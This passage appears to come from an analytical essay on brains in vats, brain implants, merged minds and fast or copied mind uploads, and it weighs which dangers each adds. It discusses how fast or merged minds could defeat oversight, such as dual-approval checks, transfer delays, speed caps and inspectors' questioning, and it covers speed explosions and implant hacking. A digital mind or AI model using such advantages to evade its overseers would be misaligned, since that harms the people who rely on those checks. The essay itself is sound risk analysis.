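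Slow fingers do not seem to be the cause. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. One record attempt took 12.78 seconds, of which the competitor spent about 5.5 studying the cube. Zheng and Meister calculated that the competitor took in 11.8 bits per second while studying it. If the hands were the bottleneck, studying the cube should have been much faster than turning it.

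Brain implants offer a more direct test because they bypass the muscles. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly two years of home use by Casey Harrell, who has the motor neuron disease ALS. The implant picks up signals from his attempts to speak, and software turns them into words. Harrell averaged 56 words per minute, compared with about 6 when he typed with head movements, according to The Compute Optimist's *AI Is Helping People With Paralysis Reclaim Their Voices*. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, has reached 75 words per minute with a prototype, according to El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026).

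Neuralink also set a record of 11.32 bits per second for moving a cursor, up from 10.39, according to CHIP.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026). Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives a range of 8 to 10 bits per second for people without paralysis using a mouse.

| Way of sending information | Speed in words per minute | Bits per second |
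|---|---|---|
| Skilled typing | 120 | 10 |
| Clear narration aloud | 160 | 13 |
| Harrell's speech implant, at home | 56 | 4.7 |
| Neuralink's speech prototype | 75 | 6.3 |
| Ordinary mouse | – | 8 to 10 |
| Neuralink's cursor record | – | 11.3 |

The conversions from words to bits use Zheng and Meister's assumptions. The cursor figures measure how quickly and accurately someone selects targets, so they are only roughly comparable with the language figures. As CHIP.pl points out, laboratories also use different tasks, and the record comes from Neuralink's own publication. Still, the speech implants are slower than a good typist, and the best cursor implant is only slightly faster than a mouse.

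Today's implants sample few neurons, so the hardware may be limiting their users. Paradromics, another maker, measured more than 200 bits per second in tests before its human trials, and compares this with about 40 for transcribed speech. Those tests measured the device's capacity, and nobody has shown that a person can produce information that fast. Angle, the company's chief executive, seems to accept this. He writes in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that perception and behaviour seem to stay below 50 bits per second across many kinds of task.

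Musk disagrees, and in October 2026 he predicted that the output of Neuralink's implants would vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing within a few years. Zheng and Meister had already predicted that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggested that he use a telephone instead of an implant.

Their figure of 10 bits per second is probably too low for some activities, since their own survey gives 28 to 45 for reading and 39 for speech across 17 languages. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist quoted in Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that studying unconscious processes such as walking could reveal much higher rates. A vat brain that flew a drone as fluently as most people walk might use those higher rates and beat someone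 with a joystick. But it would have to practise first, and the person with the joystick could use an autopilot.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, allows that the brain might contain a faster stream of plans that current measurements don't detect. He also gives a reason to expect limits. Over evolution, mammal brains have grown several thousandfold in volume, but their electrical rhythms have hardly changed. One explanation is that the brain has to keep time with muscles, which work at much the same speed in all mammals. Jiang expects better implants to bring large gains at first and much smaller ones later.

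This weakens Deutsch's hope that people will keep pace with faster minds by adding technology to their brains. An implant can take over some of the brain's work, but the evidence doesn't suggest that it can make the remaining neurons work faster.

A direct link would not speed up reading much either. The optic nerve can already carry up to about 100 megabits per second, far more than anyone can take in. A vat brain with pictures fed straight into the nerve would not need eyes, but it would read at about the same speed as a person at a screen.

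An implant could go faster by acting before its user has decided. Jiang points out that a good enough implant could detect words that a person is preparing but may not say, and movements that the person will cancel at the last moment. Unlike a keyboard, a machine that acted on these signals could do something the user only imagined doing, such as hitting a colleague. Having the implant wait for the user to confirm each action would remove most of this danger, but also much of the extra speed.

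### What a faster wire would add

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up part of a job helps less and less, because the rest of the job takes as long as ever. Suppose a job takes one day, and a share *p* of the work can run *k* times faster. That share now takes *p*/*k* of a day. The remaining share, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before. The speed-up *S* is the old time divided by the new time:

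S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Suppose a person's co-processor works 999 times as fast as they do, but they must do 10% of the work themselves. Then *p* is 0.9, *k* is 999, and *S* is about 9.9. The machine finishes its share in a little over a minute, while the person needs 2.4 hours. Even an infinitely fast machine could raise the speed-up only to 10. Letting the two work at the same time wouldn't get past that limit either, since the person would still need 2.4 hours.

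A direct link can shorten only those 2.4 hours. If half of that time is spent reading and typing, and a link makes that half four times as fast, roughly the gain from moving from 10 bits per second to 40, the person's share falls to 1.5 hours and the speed-up rises to about 16. The wired person would then finish about 60% more work than the equipped human in the same time. That could decide a close race between a thief and a security team, but it is tiny compared with the 999-fold advantage that the wired person and the equipped human both already get from the machine.

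Delegating more of the work would help far more than wiring the brain to the computer. If the person's share of the work falls from 10% to 1%, the whole job gets done about 91 times as fast, even without a direct link. Neuralink's users already delegate this way. El Español reports that the company's engineers built a function that lets a trial participant silently call up Grok, an AI agent, and give it tasks on the computer. This is an enormous gain for someone who cannot speak or move, but anyone else could type the same instructions.

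### Whether the person improves on the machine

Amdahl's formula assumes that the person's share of the work is necessary, which it may not be. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something. Combining the two tended to help when the person was better alone and to hurt when the AI was.

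Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem in a randomised trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Fifty doctors worked through difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4, then a leading language model, scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 working alone scored about 16 percentage points more than the doctors without it.

AI systems have improved greatly since these experiments, so they now outperform people on many more tasks. People may also have learned to use AI better, which would have the opposite effect.

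A wired connection to the model probably would not have helped Goh's doctors much. They could already read its answers, but they apparently struggled to ask it the right questions and to know when to believe it. A wired co-processor might make people trust the machine more, because its answers could arrive as hunches that feel like their own. They would then benefit more from good advice but be less likely to notice bad advice. The condition that Otto trust his notebook without checking has the same drawback.

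If the machine performs best without human help, the person mainly supplies the goal and the permission to act. A thief whose brain is in a vat would then be about as dangerous as a thief at a desk, since the same software would do the work for both.

### A brain apart from its body and culture

The AI researcher François Chollet has argued that a brain by itself is not intelligent. *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) disputes the idea that an AI could make itself rapidly more intelligent by redesigning its own mind. Chollet thought this idea treated intelligence as a "brain in a jar" that could become cleverer whatever its situation. He argued that a human brain is specialised for living a human life, and that a newly made one put into the body of an octopus on the sea floor might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human contact do not develop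 ordinary human abilities, and even a well-educated adult depends on books, tools and other people for most of what they can do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to Chollet the same year. He argued that if human brains are specialised for being human, the specialism is remarkably broad, since it has taken people to the Moon. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In days it surpassed everything people had learned about the game over many centuries.

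Go is a convenient example for Yudkowsky because its rules are fully known and a program can easily play millions of games. A thief who wants to learn how a bank's staff will respond to a break-in has no such simulator. But Yudkowsky seems right that an environment can be necessary for intelligence without explaining why one mind is more capable than another. A chimpanzee raised in a human home is surrounded by books and people but still does not learn physics.

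The disagreement matters less for the vat brain than it seems to, because Chollet's examples are brains that never had a normal human life. The vat brain came from an adult, so it has already had a body and an education, and its peripherals still connect it to libraries and colleagues. It has therefore not lost most of its intelligence, and it still depends on the rest of society.

A brain in a vat would lose some practical skills, though. Jiang argues that a skill such as playing the piano belongs to a whole system of brain, muscles, senses and surroundings. Copying a pianist's brain activity into another person would work only if the activity matched that person's hands and earlier training. By the same reasoning, a vat brain would have to learn to use a new robot arm, as a patient learns to use an artificial limb.

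### Exocortices and merged minds

The wires described so far connect a person to a tool. In *Coalescing Minds*, Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola (2012) imagined a much closer connection through an *exocortex*, an artificial extension that joins the brain as seamlessly as the brain's own parts join one another. The exocortex would help produce the person's instructions rather than wait to receive them.

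Their proposal depends on three assumptions. The first is that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, processes all kinds of information in much the same way, so engineers would not have to invent a different device for each ability. The second is that scientists already know enough about how areas of the cortex exchange information, and how attention selects some of it, to expect a brain and an exocortex to work together. The third is that the exocortex could gradually take over some of the brain's functions, or connect the brain to other exocortices.

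The last assumption makes merged minds possible, because engineers could join two people's exocortices. Sotala and Valpola compared joining them to a split-brain operation in reverse. The two halves of a human brain communicate mainly through the *corpus callosum*, a bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres, which surgeons sometimes cut to treat severe epilepsy. In laboratory tests after the operation, one half can respond to a picture that the other half cannot report seeing. If cutting the bundle makes one mind behave in some ways like two, adding a similar connection between two minds might make them behave like one.

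The limit of 10 bits per second does not rule this out, because it measures a person's output of choices and statements, and far more information passes between parts of the brain. An exocortex might even let someone follow several trains of thought at once. Zheng and Meister found no good explanation for why people think about only one thing at a time. A realistic model of a decision-making circuit needs only about 2,000 neurons, and the brain has room for millions of such circuits. Without knowing what limits people to one train of thought, nobody can say whether extra cortex would remove that limit.

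Merged minds are the best candidate for a danger that comes from wiring alone. Banks guard against fraud by having one employee prepare a large payment and another approve it. If the two employees shared memories and intentions, this check would be useless, although the bank's records would still show two people. Detectives could not catch them in a contradiction by questioning them separately, and neither would inform on the other. Two separate humans equipped with the same total computing power could also collude, but they would have to trust each other.

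Merging could also make people less dangerous. A thief who merged with an honest colleague might acquire the colleague's scruples, and one member who informed on the group could reveal everything it knew. Sotala and Valpola also thought minds might share memories without merging permanently, which would presumably let each person keep their own aims.

There is little evidence so far. In BrainNet, a 2019 experiment at the University of Washington, two people watched a game like Tetris and decided whether a third, who could see only part of the screen, should turn the block. Electrodes on their scalps picked up each decision, and for each yes, a magnetic pulse made the third person see a flash of light. Five groups of three chose correctly about 81% of the time. The experiment showed that a signal can pass from one brain to another, but each signal carried only a yes or no.

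Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins joined at the head, are a more suggestive, natural case. A bridge of tissue connects the parts of their brains that relay sensation, and their family and doctors report that each can sense some of what the other sees and feels. Yet they have separate personalities, and they argue. So two brains can be joined quite closely without producing a single will, though the twins' bridge is far smaller than a corpus callosum and does not link their cortices directly.

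Two uploads could presumably merge more easily than two living brains, because joining them would need no surgery. Merging is therefore a concern for uploads as well as for brains in vats.

### Isolation, dependence and tampering

A vat can also make a mind less stable and easier to control. In the early 1950s at McGill University in Montreal, William Bexton, Woodburn Heron and Thomas Scott paid male students $20 a day to lie in a small room with very little to see, hear or touch. The students wore gloves, cardboard cuffs that extended beyond their fingertips, and goggles that let in light but no shapes. Most gave up within two or three days. The students had trouble concentrating and did worse on mental tests, and many hallucinated.

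The McGill team also offered the students recorded talks in favour of ghosts and psychic powers. The isolated students changed their opinions more than students who heard the talks in normal conditions. This may be the most worrying result for safety, because whoever controlled a vat brain's senses could use boredom to make it easier to persuade. Later researchers found that an hour or so in a flotation tank usually relaxes people, so a lack of stimulation is not always harmful, although people in tanks, unlike a vat brain, know that they can get out.

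Losing the ability to move seems less damaging than losing contact with the world. Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues (2011) surveyed people with long-term locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, and most of whom communicate through eye movements. Of the 65 whose answers the team analysed, 47 called themselves happy and 18 unhappy. Only about half of those invited replied, and the unhappiest may have been less likely to reply. Even so, the result suggests a vat brain with good senses and regular company could remain much the person it had been. Harrell's experience also supports this. In Springer Nature Communities' *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, he described the day his speech decoder first worked as "pure elation".

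The vat brain would depend completely on its keepers. A person loses consciousness about ten seconds after blood stops reaching the brain, and nobody has kept a human brain conscious outside its body. In the closest experiment, at Yale University in 2019, scientists pumped a blood substitute through the brains of 32 slaughtered pigs for six hours, starting four hours after death. This restored circulation and some activity in individual cells, but the brains showed no sign of consciousness.

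A vat brain's keepers may go out of business. Zheng and Meister describe patients with retinal implants, which send signals from a camera to cells in the eye. The main companies behind the implants have closed, leaving patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes. A vat brain whose keepers closed would die unless someone else kept its pumps running.

This dependence makes the vat brain less dangerous if it has bad intentions, because its keepers can switch off its links. In Dennett's story, he flips the switch himself and immediately slumps into the technicians' arms. Keepers with bad intentions are a greater worry. They could threaten to cut off the brain's senses until it helped them. They could also show it false pictures, so that it believed it was steering a rescue drone instead of a weapon. A criminal can lie to an equipped human too, but that person can check the lie with their own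 senses.

Outsiders might gain similar power by breaking into the implants. In 2008 Daniel Halperin and colleagues used radio equipment in a laboratory to read private data from a commercial heart defibrillator and make it issue a shock. In *Brainjacking* (2016), Laurie Pycroft and colleagues considered what an attacker could do to the brain stimulators that treat Parkinson's disease. Crude attacks would drain the battery or damage tissue. More careful ones might cause pain or alter a patient's mood, impulse control or sense of reward. Doctors have already seen compulsive gambling as a side effect of stimulation, so such changes are plausible, but an attacker would need far finer control to make a patient take a particular action.

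Implants can also leak information. Ivan Martinovic and colleagues (2012) showed pictures of bank cards, cash machines and faces to volunteers wearing cheap headsets that record brain waves. The recordings made it somewhat easier to guess private facts, such as which bank a person used. A full vat interface would record far more than a headset does.

These attacks are especially dangerous because a person may notice nothing when malicious software infects a co-processor that feeds directly into their thoughts, or a stimulator that affects how much they care about being caught. An equipped human whose computer is infected may notice that its advice has become strange. Engineers can reduce the risk by limiting what the implant can write to the brain. The safest link would only read signals from the brain and send its answers to a screen, but this would remove most of what distinguishes the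 vat brain from the equipped human.

A brain in a vat still has other human limits. It thinks at human speed, however fast the machines around it run. Pumps can replace the heart and lungs, but the neurons keep ageing, and the brain can still develop dementia. There is also only one of it, so if the police seize the tank or the pumps fail, its accomplices have no copy to start up.

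## Running a mind faster than a biological brain

Nobody can make a living brain think much faster, because even fast neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, and each signal takes time to travel along a fibre and cross a chemical gap to the next cell. An upload's speed depends on the computer running it. The upload is a program that repeatedly calculates the brain's next state from its present one, typically in steps of a tenth of a millisecond. It runs at normal speed if the computer completes 10,000 steps a second, and 1,000 times faster if the computer completes ten million. The only difference the upload notices is that the outside world seems to have slowed down.

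Subjective time is clock time multiplied by the speed-up. At 1,000 times normal speed, the upload in the running example experiences about 17 minutes in a second, 17 hours in a minute and 2.7 years in a day. If the emulation reproduces the brain's need for sleep, eight hours of sleep takes 29 seconds of clock time.

A human with equal computing power still does only one day's thinking per day, and takes as long as ever to judge a result or learn from a mistake. In a different essay from the one about special fears, Rao describes modern AI as "Artificial Time" that people can attach to their own minds. That seems right for work they can hand over completely, but AI doesn't speed up the judgements they still make themselves.

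### What limits the speed

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that transistors switch billions of times a second. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* allows about a thousand clock cycles for each thought and calculates that a mind could run a million times faster than a person's. These comparisons show how much speedup might be possible, but they are little guide to how fast a real emulation would run, because simulating a neuron takes more than switching a transistor.

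Arithmetic is probably not the main obstacle to running a mind faster than a biological brain. A standard detailed model of a neuron needs roughly a thousand operations for each millisecond of brain time, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At 1,000 times normal speed, that is a billion operations a second, which one processor core can manage. Synapses add many more operations, but neurons work in parallel, so engineers can spread the simulated neurons over as many processors as they can afford.

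The harder problem is getting signals from one processor to another in time. At 1,000 times normal speed, each step has to finish in 100 billionths of a second. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. A message on that machine needs about a millionth of a second to make a single hop, which is as long as ten steps. Nerve signals also take time to travel, and the average signal in the model had 76 steps to arrive, so most would still arrive in time. But some had only one step, and the neurons that exchange those signals would have to be on the same chip or very close to it.

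The speed of light sets the final limit on how fast a simulated mind can run. At a thousand times normal speed, a simulation step would last 100 billionths of a second, in which light travels 30 metres. At a million times normal speed, light would travel only three centimetres per step. Sandberg (2018) observes in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that a very fast computer must also be very small.

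Memory is another limit. Judging by LineShine's published specifications, the simulation ran at only about 1% of its processors' theoretical maximum arithmetic speed, and much of the work was fetching scattered data. To save memory, the program recomputed synapses from random numbers whenever a signal needed them, instead of storing them. This worked only because the fine wiring was random and the synapses never changed. An upload's memories depend on one person's particular synapses, which change as the person learns, so its computer would have to store and update every one.

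Memory and the links between chips are also improving more slowly than processors. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing power has tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and link bandwidth 1.4-fold. At those rates, a thousandfold gain takes about 13 years for processing, 29 for memory and 41 for links. Hardware trends therefore favour running many uploads at normal speed over running one very fast upload.

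Special-purpose chips can already run small networks at very high speed. Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, used a system in Heidelberg whose electrical circuits physically behave like neurons, without calculating each neuron's next state. The circuits run 10,000 times faster than biological neurons, so the network went through the equivalent of more than a year of biological activity in 53 minutes.

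| Network | Neurons | Speed compared with biology |
|---|---|---|
| Heidelberg wafer, BrainScaleS-1 | 7,712 | 10,000 times faster |
| Heidelberg chip, BrainScaleS-2 | up to 512 | 1,000 times faster |
| Mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer | almost 10 million | 32 times slower |
| Part of one human hemisphere's cortex | millions | about 90 times slower |
| Human-sized network at Fudan University | 86 billion | 120 times slower |

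*A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022) gives the figure for the second chip. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) announced the mouse simulation, and Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute gave its speed to GeekWire. The hemisphere figure follows from the computing time in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026). Because the models differ greatly in detail, the table does not show how speed falls with size alone. Nobody has yet run a model near the size of a human brain at normal speed or faster.

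The Heidelberg method may not suit uploads. Schmidt and colleagues had to shrink a model of 80,000 neurons to less than a tenth of its size and lose some of its connections, and they could match only its overall pattern of firing. That is good enough for studying a typical patch of cortex, but it would not preserve a particular person.

Energy use and cost also rise with speed. The Heidelberg system uses at most 0.012 millionths of a joule each time a signal crosses a synapse. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, mentions an estimate of 10^14 such signals a second in a human brain. By these figures, an upload would use 1.2 megawatts at normal speed and 1.2 gigawatts, the output of a large nuclear reactor, at 1,000 times normal speed. A living brain uses about 20 watts. Sandberg warns that such calculations can produce any answer one likes, depending on the number of operations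 assumed. The first version of xAI's Colossus cluster, built from 100,000 graphics processors, could in theory reach about 10^20 FLOP/s. The fast upload would need a hundred such clusters working as one machine.

The first uploads might therefore think more slowly than people. However, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern points out in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* that scanning could be the last obstacle. In that case, powerful enough computers would already exist, and the first upload might run fast almost from the start, leaving little time to prepare.

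### Speed superintelligence and the speed explosion

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *speed superintelligence* for a mind that can do what a human does, only much faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, contrasts it with a collective superintelligence, made of many smaller minds, and a quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. Bostrom thought any of the three could eventually create the others. Like Aaronson's sped-up Einstein, a fast upload is compatible with Deutsch's claim about the range of human thought, but it might use its extra time to design a mind of the kind Deutsch rules out.

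Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes Bostrom's illustration of an upload running at 10,000 times normal speed. It could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. It could also watch a dropped teacup fall for what would feel like several hours, and meanwhile order a replacement, read some scientific papers and take a nap. The thesis estimate is about right, since four hours would give the upload four and a half years. The teacup estimate is too high, because a cup takes a little under half a second to fall a metre, which would feel like an hour and a quarter.

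Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, discusses what might happen if fast minds designed the computers they run on. He credits this idea of a *speed explosion* to a 1985 article by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. If the designers are themselves programs, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one and the third takes six months. The total is

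2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

so within four years the speed would pass any finite limit. Chalmers notes that physics rules out infinite speed, but he thinks the process could still go far beyond human speed. It would not require the minds to become any cleverer, which makes it separate from the better-known *intelligence explosion*, in which each machine designs a more intelligent successor.

Uploaded designers running faster than humans could design new computers sooner, but they would still have to wait for factories to build them. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, names this building time as a likely bottleneck. Suppose that designers at human speed take two years to double computer speed, and that six months of this is factory work that nobody can hurry. Ten doublings, enough for a thousandfold gain, would take them 20 years. Uploaded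 designers who sped up with each new computer would need about eight. After that, speed would double about every six months, which is very fast but not an explosion. Sotala also notes that computers have recently improved mainly by doing more things at once, which may not make any single mind faster.

### Gwern's time chamber

Gwern considers the value of speed using a chamber from the cartoon series *Dragon Ball Z*, in which people live through a year while one day passes outside. Gwern could find surprisingly few uses for this 365-fold speed-up. Nobody can leave, send a message or fetch a missing part until the year is over. A researcher whose laptop fails on the first day has wasted the year, and a team that starts with a bad idea has no outsider to tell them so. Everyone also comes out a year older, so a person who earned a dozen doctorates in a few weeks of outside time would have spent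 the best decades of their life in what amounts to a prison.

An upload would escape most of these problems. It could use the internet, although a web page that loads in one second would feel like a 17-minute wait to the upload in the running example. While it waited, it could work on something else or slow itself down. It would draw on the outside world's power stations and factories, and its body would not age. Gwern concludes that people who doubt the value of speed are often imagining an upload stuck in the chamber.

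For safety, the chamber's remaining uses matter more than its drawbacks. Gwern's best examples are contests where being first is very valuable. A hedge fund, for instance, could send its analysts in for a year to beat rival funds. Crime and war are often contests of this kind, so speed could be very dangerous even if it did little for economic growth.

### When the world is the slow part

Gwern applies Amdahl's law to the chamber, and it applies to the fast upload in the same way. If 10% of a project is physical work at normal speed, the formula gives

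S = 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/1000) ≈ 9.9

The upload faces the same limit as the wired person who had to do 10% of the work, except that the upload has to wait for events in the outside world. If a project normally takes 100 days and 90 of them are spent thinking, the upload finishes the thinking in a little over two hours. The other ten days still take ten days, which feel like 27 years to an upload that stays at full speed.

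An upload and a human with equal computing power both have to wait for events in the outside world, but the human also has to do, at biological speed, any thinking that the machines cannot. The table below compares the two on imaginary projects that would take an unaided person 100 days. The upload does all its own thinking, including the calculations.

| Project | Physical work | Human judgement | Calculation | Equipped human | Fast upload |
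|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a warehouse | 90 days | 5 days | 5 days | 95 days | 90 days |
| Developing a device | 10 days | 30 days | 60 days | 40 days | 10 days |
| Breaking into a network | 0 days | 40 days | 60 days | 40 days | 2.4 hours |

The upload is barely faster than the human at building the warehouse, four times as fast with the device, and 400 times as fast at the break-in. Its extra danger therefore depends on how much of a harmful project is judgement. If software could supply the judgement too, the equipped human would be almost as fast as the upload. Gwern expects competition to push people to hand judgement over to software, because as their tools get faster, the person eventually accounts for all the delay. High-frequency trading firms have already removed people from individual decisions for this reason.

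### Which dangers grow with speed

Running a mind faster helps most with software and planning, because testing a program on a computer or comparing plans doesn't require waiting for anyone. A fast upload that wanted to rob a bank could spend decades of subjective time studying a stolen copy of the bank's software in a few weeks. Its speed would help much less if it wanted the gold in the vault, because someone would still have to dig a tunnel at ordinary human speed.

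Speed also helps in responding to an opponent. Sandberg (2018) cites claims that a one-millisecond advantage in share trading could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Ordinary programs already react that fast, and the equipped human can run them. The upload has an advantage when the response needs thought. If the bank's security staff take ten minutes to agree on how to respond to a break-in, the upload has a week of subjective time to prepare for whatever they choose.

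Speed helps with only part of persuasion. An upload can't make a listener understand faster, and trust that takes months to develop will still take months. But when a listener pauses for five seconds, an upload running 1,000 times faster than a brain has 83 minutes to plan its next sentence. It could also hold hundreds of conversations at once by attending to each person in turn.

Experiments and construction gain least from a faster mind. A drug trial still lasts as long as the patients' bodies take to respond, and concrete sets no faster. Watching the world even becomes harder. For an upload running a thousand times faster than a brain, a camera collects only a thousandth of the usual light in each subjective second, so the picture is dim and noisy, and a robot arm that needs a second to move seems to take 17 minutes. *The Operating System of the Neuromorphic BrainScaleS-1 System* (2020)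 explains that linking the Heidelberg hardware to sensors and robots in real time is not a main goal because the hardware runs so fast. Still, planning can reduce the physical share of a project, since someone with years to plan an experiment may need to run it only once.

Speed can also prevent harm. Sandberg notes that a missile takes about 30 minutes to travel between Moscow and Washington but only about five between Islamabad and Delhi, which leaves almost no time to decide whether a launch was an accident. An upload running at 1,000 times normal speed would experience those five minutes as about three and a half days. It could use that time to examine possible causes of a false alarm, although it would still have only five minutes of new radar data.

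### A thousand years alone

Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that 1,000 subjective years of an upload's thought would be worth 1,000 ordinary years. People rarely do their best work in isolation. They need colleagues to find their mistakes, and an upload would wait 2.7 subjective years for a colleague to answer an email the next day. New scientific results would arrive just as slowly. Gwern thought that a group of academics who shut themselves away for a millennium would almost certainly waste it.

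More thinking may also bring diminishing returns. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted important advances in four historical lists and found that the number per scientist had fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists had probably grown by about as much, so the total number of advances had hardly changed. If having a thousand times as many scientists did not produce more important advances, making one scientist think a thousand times as fast may not either.

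The commenter did not post the data, and readers disagreed about the cause. One reader, who worked on the ultra-thin material graphene, thought the easy discoveries had already been made. The first graphene experiments were simple enough for many laboratories to do and earned a Nobel Prize, but within a few years even a publishable experiment was extremely difficult. A shortage of easy discoveries would slow a fast upload too. The commenter instead blamed the way science is organised, because scientists can read only a tiny part of what others write. A single fast mind would have much less trouble with this because it could do the reading itself.

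An upload's mind may age even if its hardware does not. After one calendar year, an upload running 1,000 times faster than a biological brain would have 1,000 years of memories in a brain that evolved to hold less than a century's worth. Nobody knows whether it would run out of room, become set in its ways or forget who it had been. Sandberg suggests that a person can absorb only so much change without becoming someone else, and that faster thinking uses up this "change budget" sooner. The upload might also be very lonely. Most of the students in McGill's sensory deprivation experiments could bear only two or three days of isolation, which the upload would live through in about four minutes of clock time. Other fast uploads could keep it company, but they would need their own computers.

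These objections seem strong against a thousand years of solitary science but weak against a short burst of speed. An upload that runs fast for one hour gets six weeks of subjective time, and plenty of people have worked alone for six weeks without going insane or losing their values. Finding a mistake in a bank's software also doesn't require a great discovery. Sotala points out that even a mind only 10% faster than its rivals gains more than a month a year. The most plausible danger from speed is therefore a brief lead at the right moment.

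### If everyone may run fast

Sandberg observes that if everything sped up equally, "there would be no change". A thief and a security guard who both run at 1,000 times normal speed are in the same position as a thief and a guard today, at least while they are only thinking. This supports Deutsch's view that faster thought is safe if everyone has it, though giving it to everyone requires enough computers.

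Some danger would remain even among equally fast uploads, because their surroundings would not speed up with them. If an attacker needs only to think of a new way into hospital computers, while the defenders have to test a repair and install it in thousands of buildings, equal speed helps the attacker more. It helps the defenders more if the attacker has to build something they can see. Fast systems can also go wrong without anyone intending it. Sandberg describes sudden jumps in share prices that are caused by trading programs and end before any person can react.

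People who stay biological would be in a much weaker position. The slower mind sets the pace of a conversation, so fast uploads would have a reason to deal mainly with each other. Biological people could appoint fast uploads to guard their interests, but they would struggle to check whether these representatives were honest, because a representative would experience several months in office during a single afternoon committee meeting.

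Governments could require delays or cap the speed of uploads, much as some have considered slowing share trading. Delays would be less effective. If a bank holds large transfers for a day, its staff have a day to examine them, but a dishonest upload running 1,000 times faster than a human brain has 2.7 years to prepare answers to their questions. A speed cap would remove this advantage, but it would also give up the benefits of fast thought, and it would protect people only if inspectors could find every computer powerful enough to exceed it.

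## Copying, saving and deleting a mind

An operator could use the same computers to run one upload fast or many copies of it at normal speed, and current hardware trends favour many copies. To copy an upload, the operator reads the state of its brain model and writes it to another computer. This creates two people with the same memories, who begin to differ as soon as they have different experiences. The operator can also save the state as a file and restart it years later, or delete a running copy and use its computer to run another.

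A human with equal computing power and good enough software might get as much work done as an uploaded mind, but can't copy themselves. They have to trust the software or persuade other people to share their aims, and if they die, they have no backup to continue their work.

### What a copied worker would earn

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) imagined an uploaded contract lawyer whom someone offers to pay for a copy of herself. She would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would have none of them. She doesn't mind whether more people like her exist, so she agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. The copy already knows contract law and can earn money at once, so a lender could advance the price of its hardware.

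Hanson gave no figures, so this example uses invented round numbers. Suppose a city has 1,000 contract lawyers, its businesses spend a total of $100 million a year on them however much each one charges, and a computer that can run one upload rents for $10,000 a year.

| Lawyers at work | Yearly wage | What a copy has left after rent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| 2,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
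| 5,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| 10,000 | $10,000 | Nothing |

A biological lawyer who needs $40,000 a year for food and a home has to leave the profession once it has more than 2,500 members, because the wage then falls below that amount. Copying can continue until the wage only covers a copy's rent. By then all 10,000 lawyers may be copies of one woman, and the city gets ten times as much legal work for the same money.

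Most uploads would presumably refuse to work for their rent alone, but Hanson pointed out that a few willing ones are enough to push wages down. Suppose rent is $10,000 a year. A lawyer who insists on another $5,000 to spend stops making copies when the wage falls to $15,000. If another lawyer wants only $1,000, she continues until it falls to $11,000, and the first can't find work at a wage she would accept. The market therefore favours capable people who value life even when it is hard, and lenders would speed this up by looking for them.

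Hanson expected total wealth to rise, so people who owned shares in the companies lending to uploads could grow richer even as their wages fell. People who relied only on wages would be worse off. The argument also assumes that uploads arrive before AI programs that can do the same jobs more cheaply. If the programs come first, which now seems more likely, there may be little demand for copied workers.

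Even without that demand, cheap copies could help criminals. At the invented rent, an uploaded thief could run 1,000 copies of itself as skilled accomplices for $10 million a year, without telling any outsider about the plan.

### A fresh copy for every task

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) argued that uploads willing to accept deletion would outcompete those that wanted to go on living. He noted that people work much better at some times than at others, so an employer could save an upload's state regularly and find the moment when it worked best. Whenever a short task came up, the employer would start a copy from that moment, let it finish and delete it. For a longer job, the employer would let a copy learn what the job required, save it again and use copies of the new state for the remaining parts.

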